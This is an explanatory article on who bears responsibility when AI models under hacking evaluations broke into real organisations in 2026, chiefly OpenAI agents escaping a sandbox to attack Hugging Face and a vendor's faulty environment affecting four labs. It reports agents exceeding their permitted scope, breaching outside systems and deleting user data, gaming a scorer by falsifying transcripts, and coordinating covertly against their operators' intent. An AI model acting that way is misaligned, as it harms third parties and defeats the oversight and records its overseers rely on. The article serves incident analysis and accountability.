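# Who is responsible for an AI-caused breach when the lab, its vendor and the victim each tell part of the story

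## What does it mean to attribute an AI-caused breach, and who holds the evidence?

An AI-caused breach is unauthorised access to a computer system in which an AI model chose and carried out the actions that gained the access. Several came to light in the summer of 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that were being tested for hacking skill reached the open internet and broke into the systems of real organisations. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Semafor reported in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that other breaches happened during tests with one outside firm, Irregular.

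Attributing a breach means establishing who is responsible for it. In ordinary computer crime, that mostly means identifying an unknown attacker. In 2026 the labs (the companies that develop the models) publicly identified themselves, but it remained unclear how the breaches had become possible and who owed what to whom.

### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on the world without a person directing each step (adapted from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). It is built around a model, a program that turns an input into an output. Other software passes the model's output to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model, which then generates the next step. One instruction from a person can therefore lead to thousands of actions that no person chose.

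A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for instance by limiting its internet access. Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach explains that the company's sandbox let agents fetch software through an internal package server, and that the agents escaped through that server.

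Many of the tests were *capture-the-flag tests*, a format that human security trainees also use. As Anthropic describes it in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model receives a fictional scenario, learns that a piece of secret text (the "flag") is on another machine in the network, and has to break in and retrieve it. Labs run such tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off to see what the model can do without them, so everyone else's safety depends mostly on the sandbox.

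A *misconfiguration* is a wrong setting, here a network connection that somebody meant to close but left open. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in the software itself. OpenAI's models got out of their sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's went through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open.

A *transcript* is the stored record of a run, consisting of the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. Transcripts can be very long. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that the runs in which its models broke into real systems each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

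### Three questions inside one word

"Who was responsible?" can mean any of three questions. *Technical attribution* identifies which model performed the actions and who ran it. *Causal attribution* identifies which failures and decisions made the breach possible. *Legal responsibility* concerns who owes a duty to report, prevent or compensate under a given law. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for keeping evidence about groups of AI agents. They argue that current practice conflates the questions, although each needs its own standard of evidence.

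An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A lab hires a vendor to test a new model. The vendor builds a practice network containing a made-up online shop, and the lab's instructions tell the model that it has no internet access. But one incorrect firewall rule leaves the vendor's network connected to the internet, and a real shop happens to have the same name as the made-up one. The model fails to reach the practice shop, finds the real one, tries the default password for the shop's software, and copies the addresses of 300 customers.

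In technical terms, the lab's model carried out the breach from the vendor's test network, which anyone able to compare the transcript with the shop's server log could confirm in an afternoon. In causal terms, the breach happened because the vendor left the connection open, the lab never checked it, and the shop never changed its password. Legally, if the shop's country requires whoever holds customers' data to warn them of a breach, that duty falls on the shop, even though it neither built the model nor ran the test. Whether the shop can recover its costs from the lab or the vendor is a separate question, probably under a separate law. Whether the lab can pass its share of those costs to the vendor depends on a contract that the shop has never seen.

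Real statements mix these senses. Anthropic wrote in July that many factors had contributed to its incidents, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It placed that remark in the tradition of the blameless postmortem, a review that looks for faults to repair rather than people to blame. The remark neither admits liability nor clears the vendor, though a hurried reader could take it either way. ComplexDiscovery pointed out in August, in *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, that the contract terms were not public, so outsiders could not tell how the companies had divided responsibility.

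### Why causes do not add up to a culprit

Causal attribution is difficult because the usual test can identify several causes or none. Under this "but-for" test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the shop case all three companies meet the test, since a correct firewall rule, a check by the lab or a new password would each have prevented the breach. When many agents act together, there may be no single agent that meets it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face, and removing almost any one of them would probably have changed little.

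Sardianos and colleagues offer a measure of this. Write $v(S)$ for the fall in the probability of the harm when investigators replay the events with the agents in the set $S$ removed, and $A$ for the set of all the agents. Then

$$\rho = \frac{v(A) - \sum_{a \in A} v(\{a\})}{v(A)}$$

Suppose ten interchangeable agents could each have done the damage alone. Removing one changes nothing, but removing all ten prevents the harm, so $\rho = (1-0)/1 = 1$. Now suppose three agents work in a chain and all three are needed to cause the harm. Removing any one prevents it, so $\rho = (1-3)/1 = -2$. The measure is for agents, but the same arithmetic applies to companies, and the invented breach is a chain of three. Each company's failure accounts for 100 per cent of the harm, so the shares sum to 300 per cent and cannot sensibly be read as portions of blame. Deciding which company *ought* to have acted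 requires a standard of conduct, which has to come from a law, a contract or a professional norm.

Ezell and colleagues give investigators a way to build the list of causes. They sort causes into system factors (how developers trained and designed the agent), contextual factors (its task, its tools and the information it encountered) and cognitive errors (what it misread or decided badly), and treat the three as links in a causal chain. In the shop case, the system factor could plausibly be training that rewarded persistence, the contextual factor an open connection, and the cognitive error a mistaken identification of the target. The scheme centres on the agent and its surroundings, so an investigator would still have to add people's roles, including whose job it was to check the network and whether anybody read the logs.

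Technical attribution can also be difficult. An agent can hand work to other agents, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, notes that the cause of an incident may be whoever started the process, the input data, a malicious tool, faulty communication between agents or the way they were deployed. Investigators must interpret even a complete record. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of one AI agent, places each action on a scale: the user ordered it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous order, the agent started it unprompted, or the evidence is insufficient to decide.

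### The parties and their records

The *operator* is whoever runs the model at the time of the breach. That may be the lab itself, a customer, a government institute or an *evaluation vendor*, an outside firm that builds or runs tests of a lab's models. The line between lab and vendor can be unclear. OpenAI said Irregular ran the tests of its models. Anthropic said the prompt was its own and the test environment belonged to Irregular, which leaves Anthropic in charge of the model's instructions and Irregular in charge of the network around it.

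Suppliers of software and cloud computing become involved when an agent passes through their products. OpenAI's package server was a product of the software company JFrog, though OpenAI hosted its own copy. The *victim* is the organisation whose systems the model entered. The people whose data that organisation holds are a separate party with their own interests, and a regulator usually becomes involved last.

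*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split. The company hosting a model can see the calls to the model and the account that made them, but not what the agent did outside the company's systems. The victim can see those actions but not which model or account was behind them. The table extends this split to the other parties and shows the normal case, though a contract or a court order can change any row.

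| Party | What it normally holds | What it cannot see on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Model transcripts, where it stores them; model version and safeguard settings; its contract with the vendor | The victim's server logs and customer records; the vendor's network settings |
| Operator, if neither the lab nor a vendor | Its instructions to the model; the tools and permissions it granted; logs from its own machines | How the lab trained the model; what happened inside the victim's systems |
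| Evaluation vendor | Test configuration; network logs from the test environment; contracts with each client lab | The lab's internal monitoring; in some arrangements, the full transcripts; the victim's side |
| Software or cloud supplier | Source code and reports of flaws; account and machine records for services it hosts | How a customer set up its own copy of the software; what the agent was trying to do |
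| Victim | Server logs; customer records; its own security settings | Which model acted, who ran it, and whether anyone intended the attack |
| People whose data was exposed | Notices they receive; signs of misuse, such as strange charges | Almost everything else, including the breach itself until someone tells them |
| Regulator | Reports that companies file; documents it has the power to demand | Records outside its powers, and records that nobody kept |

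A vendor with several clients may be the only party that can see that their incidents share a cause. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the vendor Irregular, traces its clients' separate disclosures to a single underlying issue. No one lab could have established that from its own transcripts.

An organisation that holds a record also may not have read it or be able to trust it. ComplexDiscovery warns that the fullest account of an incident may be in logs that an organisation doesn't routinely keep or monitor. Transcripts are often the best evidence of commands and results, but investigators can't assume they are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, by making one command appear in the record while another ran. The observed falsifications were small in scale, and the agents'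 stated aim was to fool an automated scorer.

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than the commands it ran. Anthropic said in July that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from what the model had written. Sardianos and colleagues would exclude an agent's account of its own reasoning from the causal evidence altogether, because the account itself needs explaining. That seems right for causal attribution, though the account can still help locate where a run went wrong.

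### An intruder with a name and no memory of the act

Unlike a burglar, who knows what he took and hides who he is, the operator of an AI model that causes a breach may be a well-known company that is willing to speak but doesn't know the breach happened.

The breaches Anthropic first disclosed in July dated as far back as April. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had known the test machines were online, and that the two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. As far as anyone has established, nobody knew of those breaches for about three months. Anthropic found them only by searching 141,006 past runs, which it did because OpenAI had just disclosed a breach of its own. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, surfaced in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

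Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions, but the company still could not identify the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found the same stolen credentials in their separate investigations. A company can know part of what happened, so the claim that OpenAI "did not know" needs care. On 27 June, its responders had already linked suspicious network activity to the same series of tests and advised that the run need not stop.

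Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers leave the same gap between what a victim sees and what a service provider knows, and that investigators can close it case by case, but they worry about the volume of cases. They propose planting a distinctive string, such as an odd reference number, in something the agent will read, then asking the model's host to search a short stretch of its logs for that string. In their trials, this identified the right session almost every time, provided the operator was not trying to evade it. The method works only while the agent is still reading, and it provides only technical attribution.

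An operator's sincere denial is therefore weaker evidence than a person's would be. "We have no evidence that our model was involved" can be honest even if nobody has searched. Chocron and colleagues classify cases where the operator meant no harm as unintentional harm, but they are explicit that the label describes the operator's intent and leaves open whether the operator is responsible.

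## Who broke into Hugging Face, and why did the public account keep changing?

OpenAI was both lab and operator in the Hugging Face breach. It built the models, ran the test and operated the computers the agents started from, and it has said so publicly since 21 July. Much of the rest of the story changed over the following two months, including how many agents took part, what they were looking for, when the trouble started and how much OpenAI had noticed beforehand. Investigators discovered some of these details later, but OpenAI already knew others when it made its first statement.

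### The intrusion

The test was based on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that requires agents to find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox whose only way out was the package server. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got through that server to the open internet on 8 July. They collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and took control of an application that someone had left open at Modal, a cloud computing company, to use as a base outside the sandbox. On 11 July they exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets and got into the systems behind its live service.

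OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level control over parts of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets. Both statements can be true, since most of what the agents reached belonged to Hugging Face itself.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, breaks the total down by day, with 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July. The total is a minimum because Hugging Face pieced it together from its own logs and those the agents had left on the outside base, which omit most of what happened inside OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues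 found more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another there over roughly the same days.

The two companies' timelines don't quite match either. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, an article that follows Hugging Face's successive edits, dates the first recovered administrator-level command on the outside base to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first code execution in the Modal application at 08:30, though the two times may refer to different events.

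### 16 July: a victim without a suspect

Hugging Face gave the first public account on Thursday 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, and that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and was still checking whether it affected customers or partners.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It suggested that they ran on either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. The agents actually came from a lab testing its own models with the safeguards turned down, and Hugging Face can hardly be blamed for not thinking of that. During the investigation, staff tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The company switched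 to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that it could run on its own machines.

Hugging Face didn't say how long the agents had been inside before anyone noticed. It wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July, or to Sunday if its week starts then. The agents had first got in early on the Saturday of that weekend. The company's fixes included alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests weekend alerts had been slower, though it did not say so.

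### 17 to 20 July: two investigations become one

According to OpenAI's report, the company first contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, on 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a video of a talk by OpenAI staff, gives the date as 16 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept running ExploitGym.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity around the package server. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. According to OpenAI, nothing yet connected the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July, during the cleanup, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in somebody's account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials.

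Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials as stolen. Two different intruders can steal the same credentials, so this match alone proved little. But Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. This was much stronger evidence, and seeing it required both companies' records.

OpenAI, which reported the server name match, did not say when Hugging Face had found the name. If Hugging Face's investigators had it by 16 July, they held the best clue to the operator when the company wrote that it could not identify the model. They may equally have found it later, or seen it and not recognised it.

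On 20 July, the public still had only Hugging Face's account. That day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a sign that AI was moving from assisting hacks to leading them. That description fits a criminal with a clever tool at least as well as it fits a laboratory test.

### 21 July: OpenAI's admission, and who detected what

OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models had driven the intrusion. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable "pre-release model". It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. It also wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", directly after describing the agents breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

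According to the August report, the two companies detected different intrusions, although the passage, read in order, suggests that they caught the same one. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the chain of events leading to the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own systems while it was going on. OpenAI detected the later attack on itself nearly six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered, and found out about the earlier breach by following up. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, drawing on Reuters, noted that the public accounts did not agree on how quickly OpenAI had detected its agent. They can now be reconciled, but only by reading "this anomalous activity" more narrowly than its place in the text suggests.

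More importantly, OpenAI described the test environment on 21 July as "highly isolated" without disclosing that its responders had known since 5 July that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package server. The responders found out because the agents had overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, reported a flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

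The public heard about this on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, spoke at the Black Hat security conference. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported the outage and the internal investigation that followed. Fortune (2026) reported that the speakers traced the breach to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

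In its August report, OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July that the agents had an improvised message board, or why it mattered. That may well be true, but an internal team had seen an agent using one around 26 May, and the on-call responders of 27 June had also described one. This information had not reached the people who could have acted on it, which points to a problem with how the company was run. OpenAI also estimated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It had used such monitoring mostly on its internal coding agents, and much less on research tests like this one.

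### The companies and people in between

Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline on 27 July (some sources say 28 July, possibly because of time zones), and OpenAI added an update to its post on 28 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short list. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because the 23 pages were not wholly independent. OpenAI had contributed to them, and Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's post for its account of the sandbox escape. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly asked for the agents' own records.

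These late-July documents also brought in a number of bystanders.

JFrog makes Artifactory, the program on the package server. OpenAI named it on 28 July. By then, Willison (2026) noticed, JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI staff with finding eight vulnerabilities. These flaws explain how agents reached the internet through the server, but the agents needed no flaw to create the first message board. OpenAI had given them a shared login, which they used to leave files for one another. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand the product, JFrog did not design it to stop its users from communicating. An unknown flaw in JFrog's software was one cause of the breach. Another was OpenAI's decision to rely on that software to keep hacking agents off the internet, particularly after the agents had broken it once.

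In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal insisted that nobody had compromised its platform. It said a customer had set up an application that ran code for anyone on the internet without authentication, and that the agents had stayed inside that customer's container. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, had told Reuters much the same in a remark that Willison (2026) recorded on 28 July. OpenAI's report supports Modal but is less clear on how open the application was. OpenAI wrote that the application required no authentication, yet listed an access key for it among the things the agents shared. Perhaps the key opened something else. The customer could presumably explain, but the public accounts do not identify it.

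The application was labelled "CyberGym", the name of another hacking benchmark. The label implicated the researchers behind CyberGym and ExploitGym, who had run neither the application nor the test. A benchmark's name on a server shows only whose problems someone was using. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its timeline. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face now attributed the application to an unknown third party and noted that it had an endpoint (an address that accepts requests) that the original CyberGym lacks. The corrected summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, clears ExploitGym's maintainers of any role in running OpenAI's test.

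OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read from the other two. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) described this as access to four additional services. That is a stronger claim, because entering one customer's account is a much smaller breach than breaking into the service. OpenAI did not name the services. It promised to notify their owners but did not say whether anyone would tell the account holders.

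### What the agents were after

OpenAI and Hugging Face first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, came to a different view after reading transcripts and messages at OpenAI. Their report, by Wijk and colleagues, came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from that group. ExploitGym's makers had themselves warned that some tasks might have no solution. Within four hours the agents had found a way to calculate the secret flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they tried to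 fool it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never built that check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' efforts to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI still wrote in its report that the agents had been trying to find or steal solutions. Both versions may be partly right, because hundreds of agents took part and some did download private benchmark files. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems better for the main effort, because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the flags went on to attack another company. But they hedged it ("seemed primarily motivated"), and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable.

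They also changed the account of who did it. Hugging Face's timeline had referred to "the agent", which is roughly how the attack would look from one outside base. But about 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, handed out hundreds of assignments. No person had organised the agents this way, and OpenAI had intended them to have no contact at all.

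### New evidence and old knowledge

A changed account is not in itself suspicious. It matters more whether the speaker could have given the later version the first time.

| Subject | Earlier account | Later account | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unnamed model | "Pre-release model" (OpenAI, 21 July) | Research prototype never meant for release (28 July) | OpenAI knew already what the model was for |
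| The package software | Unnamed (21 July) | Artifactory (28 July) | OpenAI knew already; JFrog needed time to fix it |
| The takeover of the package server before 5 July | Not mentioned (21 July) | Described at Black Hat (5 August) | OpenAI's responders knew already |
| Accounts on other services | Not mentioned (21 July) | Four accounts (28 July) | Mixed: OpenAI had found the Organization 1 account by 20 July and reported finding more as it searched |
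| Customer datasets | Stronger wording about test answers (Hugging Face, 27 July) | Five datasets with an apparent connection to the tests (30 July) | Apparently a more cautious reading of the same files |
| Length of the attack | One loosely worded duration (Hugging Face, 27 July) | About four and a half days in all, two and a half of them inside Hugging Face | Apparently clearer wording |
| First sign of trouble | 7 May (OpenAI, 5 August) | An agent's file on the package server on 20 April (26 August) | Apparently new evidence from old logs |

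OpenAI said it published early so that defenders would understand what had happened and what models could now do, and it promised more once its investigation was complete. It was also working with JFrog on a fix, and naming a product with an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers. These are good reasons for publishing early and withholding the technical details, but they are less convincing as reasons for leaving out the takeover of the package server. OpenAI could have said on 21 July, without helping attackers, that agents had compromised the same server a few weeks earlier. The post came out one day after the two companies had made the connection, so haste may explain that omission. It doesn't explain why OpenAI still didn't mention the takeover when it updated the post a week later.

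OpenAI's 28 July update also gave a carefully limited reassurance that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. OpenAI has not withdrawn that statement, but in August it disclosed that a model from the same family as its next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to the package server on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind. It isn't clear from OpenAI's report whether the company had identified that model by 28 July.

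### September: what happened in May

The public account changed again on 16 September, when Reuters reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found signs of earlier activity. Claims Journal republished the story as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). He said OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face users' accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like a search for a way in, but they found no sign that it had succeeded.

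OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had already disclosed the event of 13 May. The August report covers only part of it, in a short passage on an agent that needed a missing protein database file for a training task, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and used one user's exposed access token to look. The report doesn't mention a second account, unusual files or testing the servers for weaknesses. OpenAI did describe more extensive activity on 26 May, when agents used six exposed tokens and set up a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service. It also said that the earliest confirmed file agents had written to an outside platform dated from that evening. If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, files had reached Hugging Face's servers thirteen days earlier, which contradicts OpenAI's date unless the company counts only files saved to a repository.

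This seems to have been new to OpenAI as well as to the public, although the traces had been there since May. Four days earlier, *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* (Moon, 2026) had reported that agents under test also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found the activity. METR and Redwood could not have caught either case, because the period OpenAI set for their inquiry began on 26 June.

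Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July breach. Neither he nor OpenAI has found evidence that the two were part of one operation, and OpenAI says it has found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to that operation either. But its report describes a looser connection. OpenAI trained the model that led the July attack while agents still had access to the message board and the unintended route to the internet. In one of the training runs behind that model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. The July agents could therefore have learned some of their behaviour in the environment that produced the May probing, even if they had nothing to do with the probing itself.

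## How did one vendor's faulty test environment become four labs' separate disclosures?

Irregular, the evaluation vendor, was running hacking tests for several labs on machines that could reach the internet but were not supposed to. Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had used this access to break into the systems of real organisations. Irregular maintains that it was all one issue. None of the companies' statements covers every breach, so anyone who wants a full list has to piece it together from accounts that use different units, describe the cause differently and sometimes disagree.

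### How the news travelled

OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July set off the sequence. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts. By 24 July it had found three breaches, and on 27 July it told Irregular, which also supplied OpenAI. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that, separately from the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models had done something similar.

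Anthropic published first, on 30 July, and disclosed three breaches. In the *namesake breach*, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, made no progress, and found a real company with nearly the same name on the internet. It attacked that company in four runs. In the *PyPI breach*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines ran the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. In the *neighbour breach*, an unreleased research model lost its target because the test environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company whose machines had nearby network addresses.

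On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving one real website, whose name matched that of a fictional target. It added that Irregular had communicated about related incidents at "other labs", although only one other lab, Anthropic, had gone public by then. Meta confirmed the next day that its model had broken into a company during an Irregular test. For *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked Irregular on 7 August whether any other labs were affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not go into further details.

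Irregular published its own account on 14 August. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, and tried seven more times later, but the command failed because Anthropic's evaluation software was misconfigured. It gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's private information there.

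Google was the last of the four labs to disclose. On 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had the story, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reported that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google had known since the end of July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had felt the hacks did not require public disclosure.

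| Lab | How it learned | When it went public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three breaches | Its own search, 24 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | 5 August | About a week |
| Anthropic, January breach | Its own search, in August | 9 September | Between 9 and 39 days |
| Google | From Irregular, end of July | 18 September | About seven weeks |

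Irregular told Sabin in September that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. So it already knew about Google on 7 August, when its spokesperson declined to say whether there were others. Its contracts may have barred it from answering.

### Who told the victims

Anthropic says it wrote to the first three victims itself on 27 July, the same day it told Irregular. By the time it published, it had reached two of them and was still trying to reach the third. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had contacted the companies that Gemini entered. OpenAI and Irregular were vaguer. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties "were notified", without naming a sender or a date, and Irregular wrote that it had "ensured" they were notified.

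If several labs' models attacked the same small website, its owner may have received several notices about what Irregular considers one incident. Or the owner may have received only Anthropic's notice, and other companies may have relied on it when they wrote that someone had told the victims. That would be worse for the owner, because Anthropic could describe what Claude had taken but had no record of what a competitor's model had done on the same site.

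### One issue, but several ways out

Irregular wrote on 14 August that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that the disclosures since 30 July were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic had already written that its three breaches involved three different scenarios, and the January breach later added another. Both companies can be right if Irregular meant only the scenario with the badly named practice company. Most of Irregular's post is about that scenario, and it doesn't discuss the PyPI breach or the neighbour breach. But someone who read only the opening summary would reasonably conclude that the practice company's name explained all the breaches.

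The technical details in Anthropic's September assessment make it harder to call the breaches "one issue". In the namesake breach, the model's own machine was connected directly to the internet. In the PyPI breach, the model found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a way out. In the neighbour and January breaches, the models got out through the machines they were supposed to attack, which were online. No single setting obviously explains all three routes, and they are one issue only in the general sense that nobody was controlling internet access properly.

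The breaches were also spread over months. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dated them to May, which is right for Google. Anthropic's began in January, and the research model's written reasoning gives the current date as June. Constantin argued that the breaches came from one misconfigured environment, which makes them a problem of managing suppliers. If four labs had lost control of four models, the problem would instead have been what models can do. The distinction is useful, but Anthropic's later findings put its own breaches in both categories.

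The companies also differ on why the connection was open. Anthropic gave two explanations in one July post, a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These are different failures, because a misunderstanding suggests that one side may have expected the connection. OpenAI said the tests were meant to be isolated. Irregular wrote that access was unintentional, but that controlled access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. It promised a clearer process to prevent future misunderstandings.

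Sabin quoted a source who said the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically did have internet access. If that's correct, Irregular may have thought it was running a test that allowed internet access, while the labs described one to their models that did not. Either side could then have found the problem by asking the other. A written test specification from before the breaches, if one exists, would show whether the test was meant to allow internet access.

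Irregular and Anthropic also describe the models' instructions differently. Irregular said they included the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. Anthropic said none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. These statements can both be true, because giving a model an address doesn't restrict it to that address. But Irregular's account suggests that the model strayed from its directions, while Anthropic's suggests that it was given no limits.

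Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules it has since adopted for outside testers. Every prompt must list permitted targets and express limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment. The old wording, "you have no internet access", was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat real websites as fake. Testers must also check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and run a monitor that can end it.

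### What happened to the namesake company

Anthropic's two descriptions of the namesake breach differ mainly in their verbs. In July, it wrote that the four runs had extracted credentials and "obtained access to" a database with several hundred rows of live data. It called this the most serious impact it had found.

The September account, based on the most aggressive of the four runs, describes considerably worse behavior. Anthropic reported that the model downloaded every user's email address, read user data, deleted a user's account and retrieved people's chat histories. The model's notes mention 433 users, which fits "several hundred rows". The model stopped when the site's server no longer responded.

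The July description was accurate, but "obtained access to" could mean that the model had only viewed a list. Anthropic already had the transcripts in July, so the fuller version probably came from reading them more closely. Irregular's August post used nearly the same mild phrase, "obtaining access to a production database".

Anthropic also found that, before Claude reached the site, its user list already contained entries such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF usually stands for capture-the-flag). Anthropic suspects other AI models had left them, which is consistent with Irregular's statement that different customers' models attacked the same domain. It also means that no single lab can give the owner a complete account of the damage.

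Some corrections instead reduced the reported extent of the incident. In September, Anthropic wrote that the research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, then corrected the number to one a day later. It also revised the reported time the malicious package had been online from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, close to its July figure.

### Irregular's reasons and its critics

Irregular said it waited to publish its post until its customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. A vendor that works for competing labs has good reason to let each of them speak first, and may have promised to. Irregular also said most of its findings had already appeared in the labs' disclosures, so it would focus on its own test environment.

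Irregular's post is inconsistent about whose comments the company had waited for. The summary says "all relevant customers", while the main text says "some of the relevant parties". The second was accurate, since Google had said nothing and would not for another five weeks. Perhaps Irregular did not count a customer that had no plan to comment. Even so, the summary encouraged readers to think that only three labs were involved.

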